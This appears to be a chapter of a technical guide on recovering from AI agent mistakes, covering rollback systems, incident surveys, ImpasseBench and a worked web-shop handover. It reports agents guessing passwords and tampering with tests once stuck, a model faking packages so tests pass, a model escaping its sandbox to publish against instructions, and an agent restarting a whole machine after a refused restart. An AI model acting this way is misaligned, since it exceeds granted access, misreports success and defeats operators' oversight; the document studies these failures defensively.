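With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks by carrying on and 87.8 per cent with AgentRewind. Starting again with notes from earlier attempts gave a result between the two. Zhuang and colleagues also tried having a second model reject unsafe actions before they ran. This did much worse than carrying on when the agent used GPT-5.4, and about the same when it used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, starting again was the worst of the three options tested, at 70.8 per cent, with carrying on at 78.7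 per cent and AgentRewind at 83.1 per cent.

In one task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then build a catalog of image files without altering six that had been deliberately damaged. Because of a wrong setting, the catalog program overwrote those six files with valid images.

The agent that carried on made new versions of the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. The agent that started again recovered the originals each time but also lost its finished repair of the library. After 26 restarts, it had met eight requirements. The third agent went back to just before it built the catalog, so it kept the repair, recovered the files, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

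Zhuang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting both methods from identical copies of 50 stuck runs. Carrying on rescued 8 per cent of the runs and AgentRewind rescued 30 per cent, so most stayed stuck with either method.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, and it relies on an outside program to signal that a run has stalled. The web shop has no hidden checklist, though a failing test order can partly serve the same purpose.

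### Why the lesson should stay

Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8 per cent |
| Context not rewound | 65.9 per cent |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2 per cent |
| No memory of the failed attempt | 51.2 per cent |
| Files not restored | 43.9 per cent |

Two of the partial versions did worse than never rewinding. If the context is rewound but the files aren't, the agent works from a history that no longer matches the disk. If everything is rewound and no memory remains, the agent may well repeat its mistake. Keeping the full record is less harmful, but the agent still reads about files that no longer exist and conclusions it has already abandoned.

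After a failed attempt, an agent should restore the environment to its earlier state so that the damage doesn't affect the next attempt. It should also keep what it learned, since that may be the only useful thing the attempt produced.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do both. Their method, ReTRAIL, lets the agent leave an unpromising path before it has failed outright, write down what it learned, and resume from an earlier state. During training, the reward for each written lesson was

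r = v⁺ − v⁻,

where v⁻ is the progress the agent made on the abandoned path and v⁺ is its progress on the next path from the same starting point. A lesson therefore earned a positive reward only if the agent got further the second time.

| Task | No rewinding | Rewinding, one attempt | Rewinding, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 58.8 per cent | 63.5 per cent | 95.3 per cent |
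| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a maze) | 76.6 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 93.7 per cent |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 92.7 per cent | 94.0 per cent | 98.5 per cent |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 56.7 per cent | 62.0 per cent | 71.2 per cent |

A rewind command helps a model little unless the model has learned when to use it. The same model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did slightly worse on all four tasks when it could rewind within a single attempt. Replacing the written lesson with the raw record of the abandoned path also lowered the agent's success on MineSweeper with three attempts, from 95.3 to 69.7 per cent.

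MineSweeper makes the method look better than it is, though, because a player who steps on a mine and goes back has lost only an attempt and now knows where that mine is. Ye and colleagues themselves warn against treating the restoration of a benchmark as a reversal of real consequences.

If the web shop's agent writes down what it learned in a file on the staging server, restoring the server erases those notes. The harness should store them somewhere the rollback doesn't reach, along with a log of every email and outside request, so that the operator can tell which effects still need attention.

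### What it takes to save the state

STRATUS and AgentRewind mostly restore what they control directly. Planarian, a runtime built by Guo and colleagues, is meant to undo changes in outside services as well.

On the agent's own machine, Planarian saves the files and the running programs together. It records only what has changed since the last checkpoint, which in one set of tests made saving ten times faster than taking full copies. It pauses the programs while it saves so that the files and the memory are captured at the same moment.

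Many outside services offer no way to save their state, so Planarian puts a proxy, a program that passes requests along, between the agent and the service. For example, when the agent sends a request to delete rows from a database, the proxy saves the old rows, runs the deletion, and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. The database therefore never makes the change without saving the information needed to undo it. To roll back, the proxy reverses the agent's changes, starting with the most recent. Guo and colleagues call these steps compensating actions, although putting the old rows back is really an inverse operation.

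Planarian added only 1 to 3 per cent to the completion time of system and database administration tasks. Its larger drawback is that it blocks any outside request from the agent that it has no way to reverse. The prototype supports database statements, and each further kind of service would need its own rules.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the records the agent works on. Suppose the agent raises a price from 20 to 25 euros and a colleague then corrects it to 24. A rollback would reset the price to 20 and erase the colleague's correction.

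When it rolls back, Planarian keeps the agent's context and adds a notice describing the restored state. AgentRewind did better when it removed the abandoned part of the context, but no test has compared the two designs directly, and a clear notice may prevent much of the confusion that keeping the abandoned part causes.

Another option is to hold changes back until someone has reviewed them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. This works for files, but holding an email for review just means it hasn't been sent yet.

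### What people don't get back

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm and 49 demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect, so the study of consequences excludes them and covers the remaining 207.

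Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Total loss | 23 per cent |
| Partial loss | 17 per cent |
| Recovery with substantial effort | 29 per cent |
| Easy recovery | 31 per cent |

Forty per cent of cases were at least partly unrecoverable. Some of the people affected had no backup, and others lost work they hadn't yet saved to version control. Restoring a file also doesn't undo the leak of a password or key.

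In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, so restoring a copy of the project alone would not have undone all of it. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so a rollback that waits for the agent to ask for it would often come too late.

The 40 per cent figure comes from reports people chose to write, so it does not measure the chance that an agent's mistake is permanent. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they quickly restored, and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The figure also depends on an agent's labels. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 100 reports by hand to develop definitions, had the agent use them to label all the reports, and then reviewed its labels.

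In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected a broader set of incidents for their ROGUE-AI project. Over six rounds, agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. Other agents checked each record against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after corrections, while 2 conflicted with their sources and 7 remained unconfirmed.

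Of the 72 incidents in which harm was real rather than demonstrated, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents were doing what their task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. This makes backups more important, because a defense that looks for malicious instructions would find none.

Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent when the hazard was absent. The rebuilt situations were chosen because an agent had already failed in them, and the catalog includes only failures that somebody published, so neither gives an overall failure rate.

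In early 2026, Claude Code took down the systems behind DataTalks.Club's live site by running `terraform destroy`, a command that removes all the rented machines and databases in a configuration. The hosting provider later restored the data. PocketOS's provider also turned out to have copies of the backups that had seemed lost. Such copies are worth asking about after an accident, but customers can't count on them unless they arranged for them in advance.

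### A migration that fails halfway

Suppose the web shop's payment address is now correct, orders go through again, and the developer asks the agent to prepare staging for a new version of the shop. This requires a migration, a change to how the database stores its data, because the new version keeps prices in cents instead of euros.

| Time | Event | After restoring the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The harness saves a snapshot of the database | The database returns to this state |
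| 14:05 | The migration converts half of the prices, then stops with an error | The conversion is gone, as intended |
| 14:00 to 14:40 | Testers place 36 orders | The orders are gone too |
| 14:00 to 14:40 | The shop sends 36 confirmation emails | The emails are still in the inboxes |
| 14:00 to 14:40 | The payment provider records 36 test payments | The payments are still on record |

At 14:40 the agent notices the error and restores the snapshot. The prices are correct again, and the rollback passes the agent's own check. But 36 people now have confirmations for orders the shop has no record of. In the public shop, they would also have paid.

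The rollback also returns the database's order-number counter to an earlier value, so the next order gets a number that already appears in somebody's email. Idempotency keys prevent retries from having duplicate effects, but if the shop builds them from order numbers, the payment provider may treat the new order as a repeat of the old one and block a genuine payment.

*DART* (2026) concludes that saved state is necessary but not sufficient when later work must be preserved. The harness must also determine which parts of that state it can restore without contradicting later events.

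A better recovery takes a few more steps:

1. Stop the shop from accepting orders.
2. Save a copy of the damaged database, which holds the shop's only full record of the 36 orders.
3. Load the 14:00 snapshot into a new database, leaving the damaged one alone.
4. Copy the 36 orders across with their original numbers, and correct any prices that the migration made a hundred times too high. Keep the emails switched off, and set the counter past the highest number.
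5. Compare the orders with the provider's records, and refund or correct any payment for a wrong amount.
6. Send one test order, then reopen the shop with the new database.

Repair work grows with the age of the snapshot. If orders arrive at a rate of r per minute and the snapshot is t minutes old, restoring it removes about r × t orders. Here that is 0.9 × 40 = 36 orders. If the agent had checked the migration at 14:10, restoring the snapshot would have removed nine. At two minutes of work per order, the extra thirty minutes added 54 minutes to somebody's repair work.

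An inverse operation might have avoided most of this. If the migration had kept a list of the prices it converted, the agent could have divided just those by 100 and left the orders in place, though some orders would still have needed corrected amounts. Running the conversion in a single transaction would have been better still, because the database would have discarded the unfinished change automatically.

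### Restore once before the agent starts

A backup that nobody has ever restored may be incomplete, damaged or locked with a missing password. Before the agent starts work, the operator should test the backup by restoring it onto a separate machine. As with any copy of the shop, the operator should first cut the machine's outside connections, then start the shop, compare the number of orders with the original and look up a few recent ones.

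The operator has to keep the backup somewhere the agent can't write to. A second folder on the same server isn't enough, and neither is storage that the agent's hosting token can delete. To check this, the operator can put a worthless file next to the backup and try to delete it with the agent's credentials. If the deletion works, the agent could delete the backup too, and the operator should move the backup to an account that the agent's credentials can't access.

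The operator should also time the restore. If it takes three hours, an agent deciding whether to run one more check before a risky change should assume a mistake would waste at least that much time.

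## Recognising that the agent is stuck and handing over

Restoring a backup lets an agent try again, but there are some faults it can't fix however many times it tries. Suppose the web shop's agent sent its fourth test order to the address in the payment provider's manual, and the provider replied at once with `401 Unauthorized: API key expired`. The agent now knows that the shop was using the wrong address, but correcting it won't be enough because the shop's key has expired. Only someone with access to the company's account at the provider can issue a new one, so the agent has reached an impasse, meaning that it can't continue without outside help.

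The agent can still go wrong in two ways. Over-persistence means continuing to try after its own observations show that it needs help. For example, it might search the server for another key and find the one for the public shop, which charges real cards. A premature handoff means giving up before making reasonable checks and retries, as the agent would have done by stopping at the first timeout.

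### When the agent has seen enough

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes with a benchmark called ImpasseBench. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and added one of twelve blockers to each run.

| Group | Blockers | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system, no space to write, unreadable source code, source code the agent may not change, missing package, sandbox lost early | Check for a way to recover, then report what help is needed |
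| Verification limits | Unreadable tests, damaged Python installation, sandbox lost after an edit | Save useful changes and state what is untested |
| Temporary faults | One failed Git call, two failed sandbox calls | Retry and carry on |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug isn't there | Check, then report it |

Eight models attempted the tasks, once with basic tools and once with an extra tool for requesting help. This produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each, including some without a blocker. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could end a run honestly by submitting its work marked as unverified and explaining why.

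For each blocker, a card that the agent never saw listed what it had to observe before the evidence counted as sufficient. In simplified notation, the evidence is sufficient at step t if

1[ℓₜ ≥ k] · dₜ · rₜ = 1.

Here ℓₜ is the longest run of consecutive relevant failures so far, and k is the number the card requires. The value of dₜ becomes 1 once the agent has seen the cause, and rₜ becomes 1 once it has made any recovery attempt the card requires. Chen and colleagues call the first step that meets the condition t*.

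For a lost sandbox, k is 3, because the temporary version of that fault produces the same error twice and then clears. For a missing package, the agent must also have tried to install it and failed. These thresholds are rules of the experiment, and reaching t* doesn't prove that no repair exists.

### What agents do after that point

With the basic tools, agents facing a persistent barrier collected enough evidence in 98.6 per cent of runs. On average, they reached that point at step 7.5 and then made another 38.9 calls. Only 20.3 per cent of the runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34.0 per cent used all 80 steps. The limit was generous for ordinary work, since 98.5 per cent of runs with a temporary fault or no fault finished within it.

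When Kimi K2.5 lost the sandbox early, 79.3 per cent of its calls after t* exactly repeated a call it had already made since t*. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure was 5.9 per cent, even though it made about 74 calls after t*. A harness that looks for repeated commands would therefore flag most of Kimi's calls after t* but few of Haiku's.

Some agents also tried things they had no permission to do, such as guessing a password, reading protected credentials or tampering with existing tests. They made at least one such unsafe request in 3.89 per cent of the runs. This figure includes refused requests, so it measures attempts rather than damage. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for more than half of these runs, while the two Qwen models had none.

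Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after t*. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had sufficient evidence by step 13 that it couldn't edit a source folder. It guessed passwords at step 69 and tampered with the test setup at step 74. Roughly five in six calls came after t*, so most unsafe requests would have come then even by chance, but none were detected among the earlier calls. Agents probably try ordinary fixes first and turn to forbidden ones when those run out.

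### A tool for requesting help

The extra tool, `escalate_to_human`, ends the run and files a ticket describing the problem and the help the agent needs. Under its instructions, the agent should use the tool for lasting infrastructure problems that it can't fix.

Agents with the tool took just as long to collect the evidence, but they stopped much sooner afterwards. The average number of calls they made after that fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share with an unsafe request after t* fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. Part of the drop in unsafe requests comes from agents stopping sooner and so making fewer requests overall.

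The effect depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Reached the limit with basic tools | Reached the limit with the extra tool | Filed a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 93.7 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 90.8 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 93.7 per cent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8 per cent | 12.2 per cent | 82.0 per cent |
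| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 per cent | 13.8 per cent | 82.0 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 per cent | 25.8 per cent | 68.9 per cent |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 49.4 per cent |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6 per cent | 0 per cent | 19.7 per cent |

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool. It seldom reached the limit anyway, because it usually submitted unverified work first. Submitting such work ends the run honestly, but without a request for anyone to remove the blocker.

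The type of blocker also mattered. When a package was missing, agents filed a ticket in only two of 264 runs. They may treat installing packages as part of the job and so not recognize a missing one as a reason to ask for help.

### A reminder from the harness

Chen and colleagues tested a reminder for models that don't use the tool. The harness checks for a combination of results that suggests the agent is stuck, such as a refused edit, a file owned by another account and a refused attempt to change that file's permissions. It then adds a message after the tool result that lists these observations together, prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible, and offers a partly completed ticket. The agent can still carry on.

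They tried this with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 tasks from another benchmark, using five of the persistent barriers. Both versions of the harness included the tool for requesting help. Whenever the agent filed a ticket, a script removed the blocker and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The reminder raised the share of runs with a ticket from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent, and the share that ended in a correct repair from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent.

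Most of the gain came from files the agent could read but not change, where tickets rose from 4 to 79 in 102 runs. Tickets did not rise when the connection to the sandbox failed (they went from 62 to 59), because the harness sent no reminders for connection errors, which may be temporary.

The researchers had also set a target in advance for showing that the reminder did no harm on 149 tasks without a blocker, but missed it. Success was 50.3 per cent without the new harness and 49.0 per cent with it, and the data couldn't rule out a much larger loss. However, the harness sent no reminders in those runs, so the difference is probably due to chance.

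### Ordinary work in a locked-down system

ImpasseBench can't measure how often agents run into restrictions in normal use, because its blockers are deliberate. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under restrictions typical of large companies. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights and could write only to a few folders and reach only approved websites. The agents were not told about the restrictions.

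About a third of the trials with complete records, 675 of 2,051, had at least one refusal. Trials that hit the network block recorded 10.5 refusals on average, compared with 1.4 for those that hit a limit on privileges. Some programs retry a failed download automatically, so these averages don't measure how often the model itself retried.

The agents seldom responded by stopping. On the 82 tasks that still had a permitted solution, the success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent, but the share of runs that failed by ending early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. Most of the additional failures were timeouts and wrong solutions.

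But agents were often right to carry on. In 32 of those tasks, the restrictions blocked the standard solution but left another one open, such as getting the same packages from an approved site. Agents solved 54.5 per cent of these, down from 70.3 per cent without restrictions. Carrying on could be expensive, however. On a task that involved building a compiler, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate stayed at 84 per cent while its median cost nearly tripled.

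A refusal can therefore rule out one way of reaching a goal without ruling out the goal itself. Downloading a package from an approved site respects the restriction, because the operator chose which sites to allow. But when the system blocked the web shop's agent from restarting one program, the agent restarted the whole machine, which had the same effect the refusal was meant to prevent. If an agent can't tell whether a restriction covers an effect or only one way of causing it, it should ask.

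### Tasks that can't be done

An agent can also hide that it is stuck by producing something that looks like success. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a project report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) had agents set up software that needed a package they couldn't legitimately get. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests.

In the agent system SetupX, the model Qwen3.5-Plus faked the package in all 16 runs where the prompt had no rule against it, and still did so in 15 of the 24 runs where the prompt included such a rule. In one run, the agent acknowledged the rule and then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

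Matter then built a simpler agent to compare several safeguards. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with tests that passed only because the agent cheated.

| Safeguards | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and the policy, with an added rule against fake packages | 2 | 0 |
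| A direct rule against fake packages in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule and the tool, with the run ending once the agent reports | 0 | 0 |

The tool had no effect by itself. This seems compatible with ImpasseBench's findings, because ImpasseBench told agents to use its tool for the kind of problem they were facing, whereas the categories in Matter's tool didn't include a missing package. Their results for missing packages also agree, since ImpasseBench's agents almost never filed a ticket for one.

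The direct rule alone mostly stopped Qwen3.5-Plus from cheating, but the 13 honest runs all continued to the 60-step limit. With the tool and an automatic ending added, 15 of 16 runs finished with a report that the setup had failed.

Other instructions can also cancel out a rule. When Matter moved the full set of safeguards into another system, Repo2Run, the agent still cheated in 13 of 16 runs, even with a reporting tool built in the same way. The cheating stopped only after Matter replaced the system's original prompt, which heavily emphasised passing tests. Each condition had only 16 runs on two impossible projects, so small differences in these counts mean little.

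An operator should therefore list the situations in which the agent must stop, such as an expired key or a missing package, and make sure that no other instruction requires it to succeed no matter what.

### When persistence leads past a limit

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

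In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the public project it was working on asked for contributions on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a way around the sandbox's restrictions, found one and published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. In another case, the model circumvented a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on its own.

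OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

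The cases OpenAI chose to publish can show that the behavior happens and roughly how it comes about, and they are believable partly because they embarrass the company. They can't show how common the behavior is, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. It also gives no counts for the earlier models, so the size of the increase is unknown. A company may also prefer to publish problems it believes it has fixed. ImpasseBench provides the counts missing from OpenAI's account, but it tested other models on invented faults.

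### A theory of asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when an agent can rely on asking in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round t, the agent sees a situation xₜ and either chooses an action aₜ or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, aₜ) is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe. The agent tries to maximize the product

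μ₁(x₁, a₁) × μ₂(x₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, a_T),

which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. In an ordinary sum of rewards, later successes can make up for one terrible round. In a product, a single zero makes the whole result zero.

The paper first shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It then gives an algorithm for mentors whose behavior a program could learn in the usual setting, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. With this algorithm, the share of rounds the agent spends asking approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, and so does the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's.

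The guarantee requires that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. Copying advice from one situation to another must reduce the payoff by no more than a constant times the distance between the two. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

This assumption is hard to meet on a server. The staging database and the public one may look nearly identical to the agent, but a deletion that is harmless in staging would be disastrous in the public database. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless administrator may end up no safer than the administrator.

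In the theory, the mentor always answers, but a company has to pay someone to do so. If 40 sessions a day each produce five questions and each question takes four minutes, answering them takes more than 13 hours, or nearly two people's working days. The person answering may also be asleep when a question arrives, or may approve requests without reading them after the first hundred.

The reminder experiment gives a rough idea of what help can achieve. With reminders, the script removed the blocker 134 more times and the agent completed 72 more repairs. If a person needed ten minutes to remove each blocker, each additional repair would take about 19 minutes of their time. The script also responded immediately and never made a mistake, whereas most help desks are slower and less reliable.

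### When stopping wastes useful persistence

One objection is that agents are valuable partly because they don't give up easily. OpenAI's long-running model also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, and an agent trained to hand over at the first difficulty would be much less likely to do that.

ImpasseBench found a few cases of this kind of loss. When the sandbox failed for two calls and then recovered, ten of 816 runs with the extra tool ended in a ticket, and none of the ten contained a repair. Nine of them were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent, though some of that drop may be chance.

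In all ten runs, the first call to fail was an edit. An edit was also the first call to fail in 14 other runs by Terra and Kimi K2.5, but in these the agent carried on. All 14 produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. In ten of the 14, the agent made its changes through the shell and never went back to the editor, so carrying on didn't require repeating the failed call.

An agent can also repeat a useless action and give up on its goal at the same time. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) examined logs from research agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 180 cases, an agent used up its retries on a blocked website without trying another source, such as an archived copy or a different site. The logs don't show that anyone had approved the other sources, so an operator would still have to decide which ones are acceptable.

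Pei and colleagues let two versions of their system develop written guidelines from experience. When a page was blocked, the version aimed at efficiency learned to pass the problem quickly to another agent, while the version aimed at thoroughness learned to look for alternative sources. On one benchmark, the first version solved 44.9 per cent of the tasks and the second solved 46.1 per cent, but 57.0 per cent were solved by at least one of the two. The versions differed in many other guidelines too, but the result suggests that neither habit is best for every task.

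For faults that may be temporary, a little arithmetic shows why a few retries are usually enough. Suppose 10 per cent of connection failures are lasting, and a retry during a temporary failure has a 30 per cent chance of failing again. After n failed retries, the chance that the fault is lasting is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ).

| Failed retries | Chance that the fault is lasting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 per cent |
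| 1 | 27 per cent |
| 2 | 55 per cent |
| 3 | 80 per cent |
| 5 | 98 per cent |

Handing over after the first failure would be wrong nine times out of ten, but an agent that keeps trying after the fifth retry is almost certainly wasting time. The retries have to be far enough apart for a temporary fault to clear. If a key has expired, the agent doesn't need to retry, because the error message gives the cause and waiting won't renew the key.

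The agent should hand over when it has no untried step that is both permitted and likely to change the result. It should first finish any useful work it can do without help.

### What the next person needs

A handover is useful only if the recipient can act on it without rereading the whole run. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from the persistent barriers. It judged 74.1 per cent to contain enough information and the rest to need some clarification. Nearly all the tickets fully described the blocker, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7 per cent only partly described the agent's progress, such as what it had changed and whether it had tested the result.

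Models that frequently asked for help didn't always write useful tickets. Kimi K2.5 filed a ticket in 82.0 per cent of runs, but only 52.7 per cent of its tickets had enough information. Terra, which rated the tickets, gave its own the highest score, 92.1 per cent. It didn't see which model had written each ticket, but it may still have favoured its own style, and no human checked its ratings.

The template below adds fields for changes, side effects and risks, because those matter more in a live system than in a benchmark. Before filling in the template, the web shop's agent sets the payment timeout in the settings file back to two seconds. It leaves keys out of the ticket, because more people are allowed to read the ticket than to use the keys.

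| Field | Entry for the failing orders |
|---|---|
| Problem | Staging orders fail because the payment provider's test key has expired. The address in `payment.env` is also wrong. |
| Evidence | The last paid order was at 22:51 yesterday. Someone changed `payment.env` at 23:04. Orders to the address in that file time out. A test order to the address in the provider's manual returned "401 Unauthorized: API key expired". |
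| Attempts | Four test orders, a longer timeout and a restart of the machine. No order went through. |
| Why the agent stopped | It can't issue a new key. It has not searched for or used any other key. |
| Changes still in place | The timeout in the settings file is back to 2 seconds, but the running order program will use 30 seconds until someone restarts it. |
| Side effects | The system refused a restart of the order program, and the agent then restarted the whole machine through the hosting API without asking. This interrupted a colleague's test. The failed test orders are still in the database and may be holding stock. A customer received a confirmation of an order she never placed. |
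| Not yet known | Whether payments work with a new key, and why someone changed `payment.env`. |
| Help needed | Someone with access to the provider's account should issue a new test key and put it in `payment.env`. The developer should correct the address there and restart the order program. |
| Risk while waiting | Failed orders hold their connections for 30 seconds, so testers should not send large batches before the restart. |
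| Resume when | `payment.env` contains the new key and the correct address, and the order program has restarted. |
| Next step | Send the one remaining test order, in test mode and without a customer's address. It should be paid within two seconds. |
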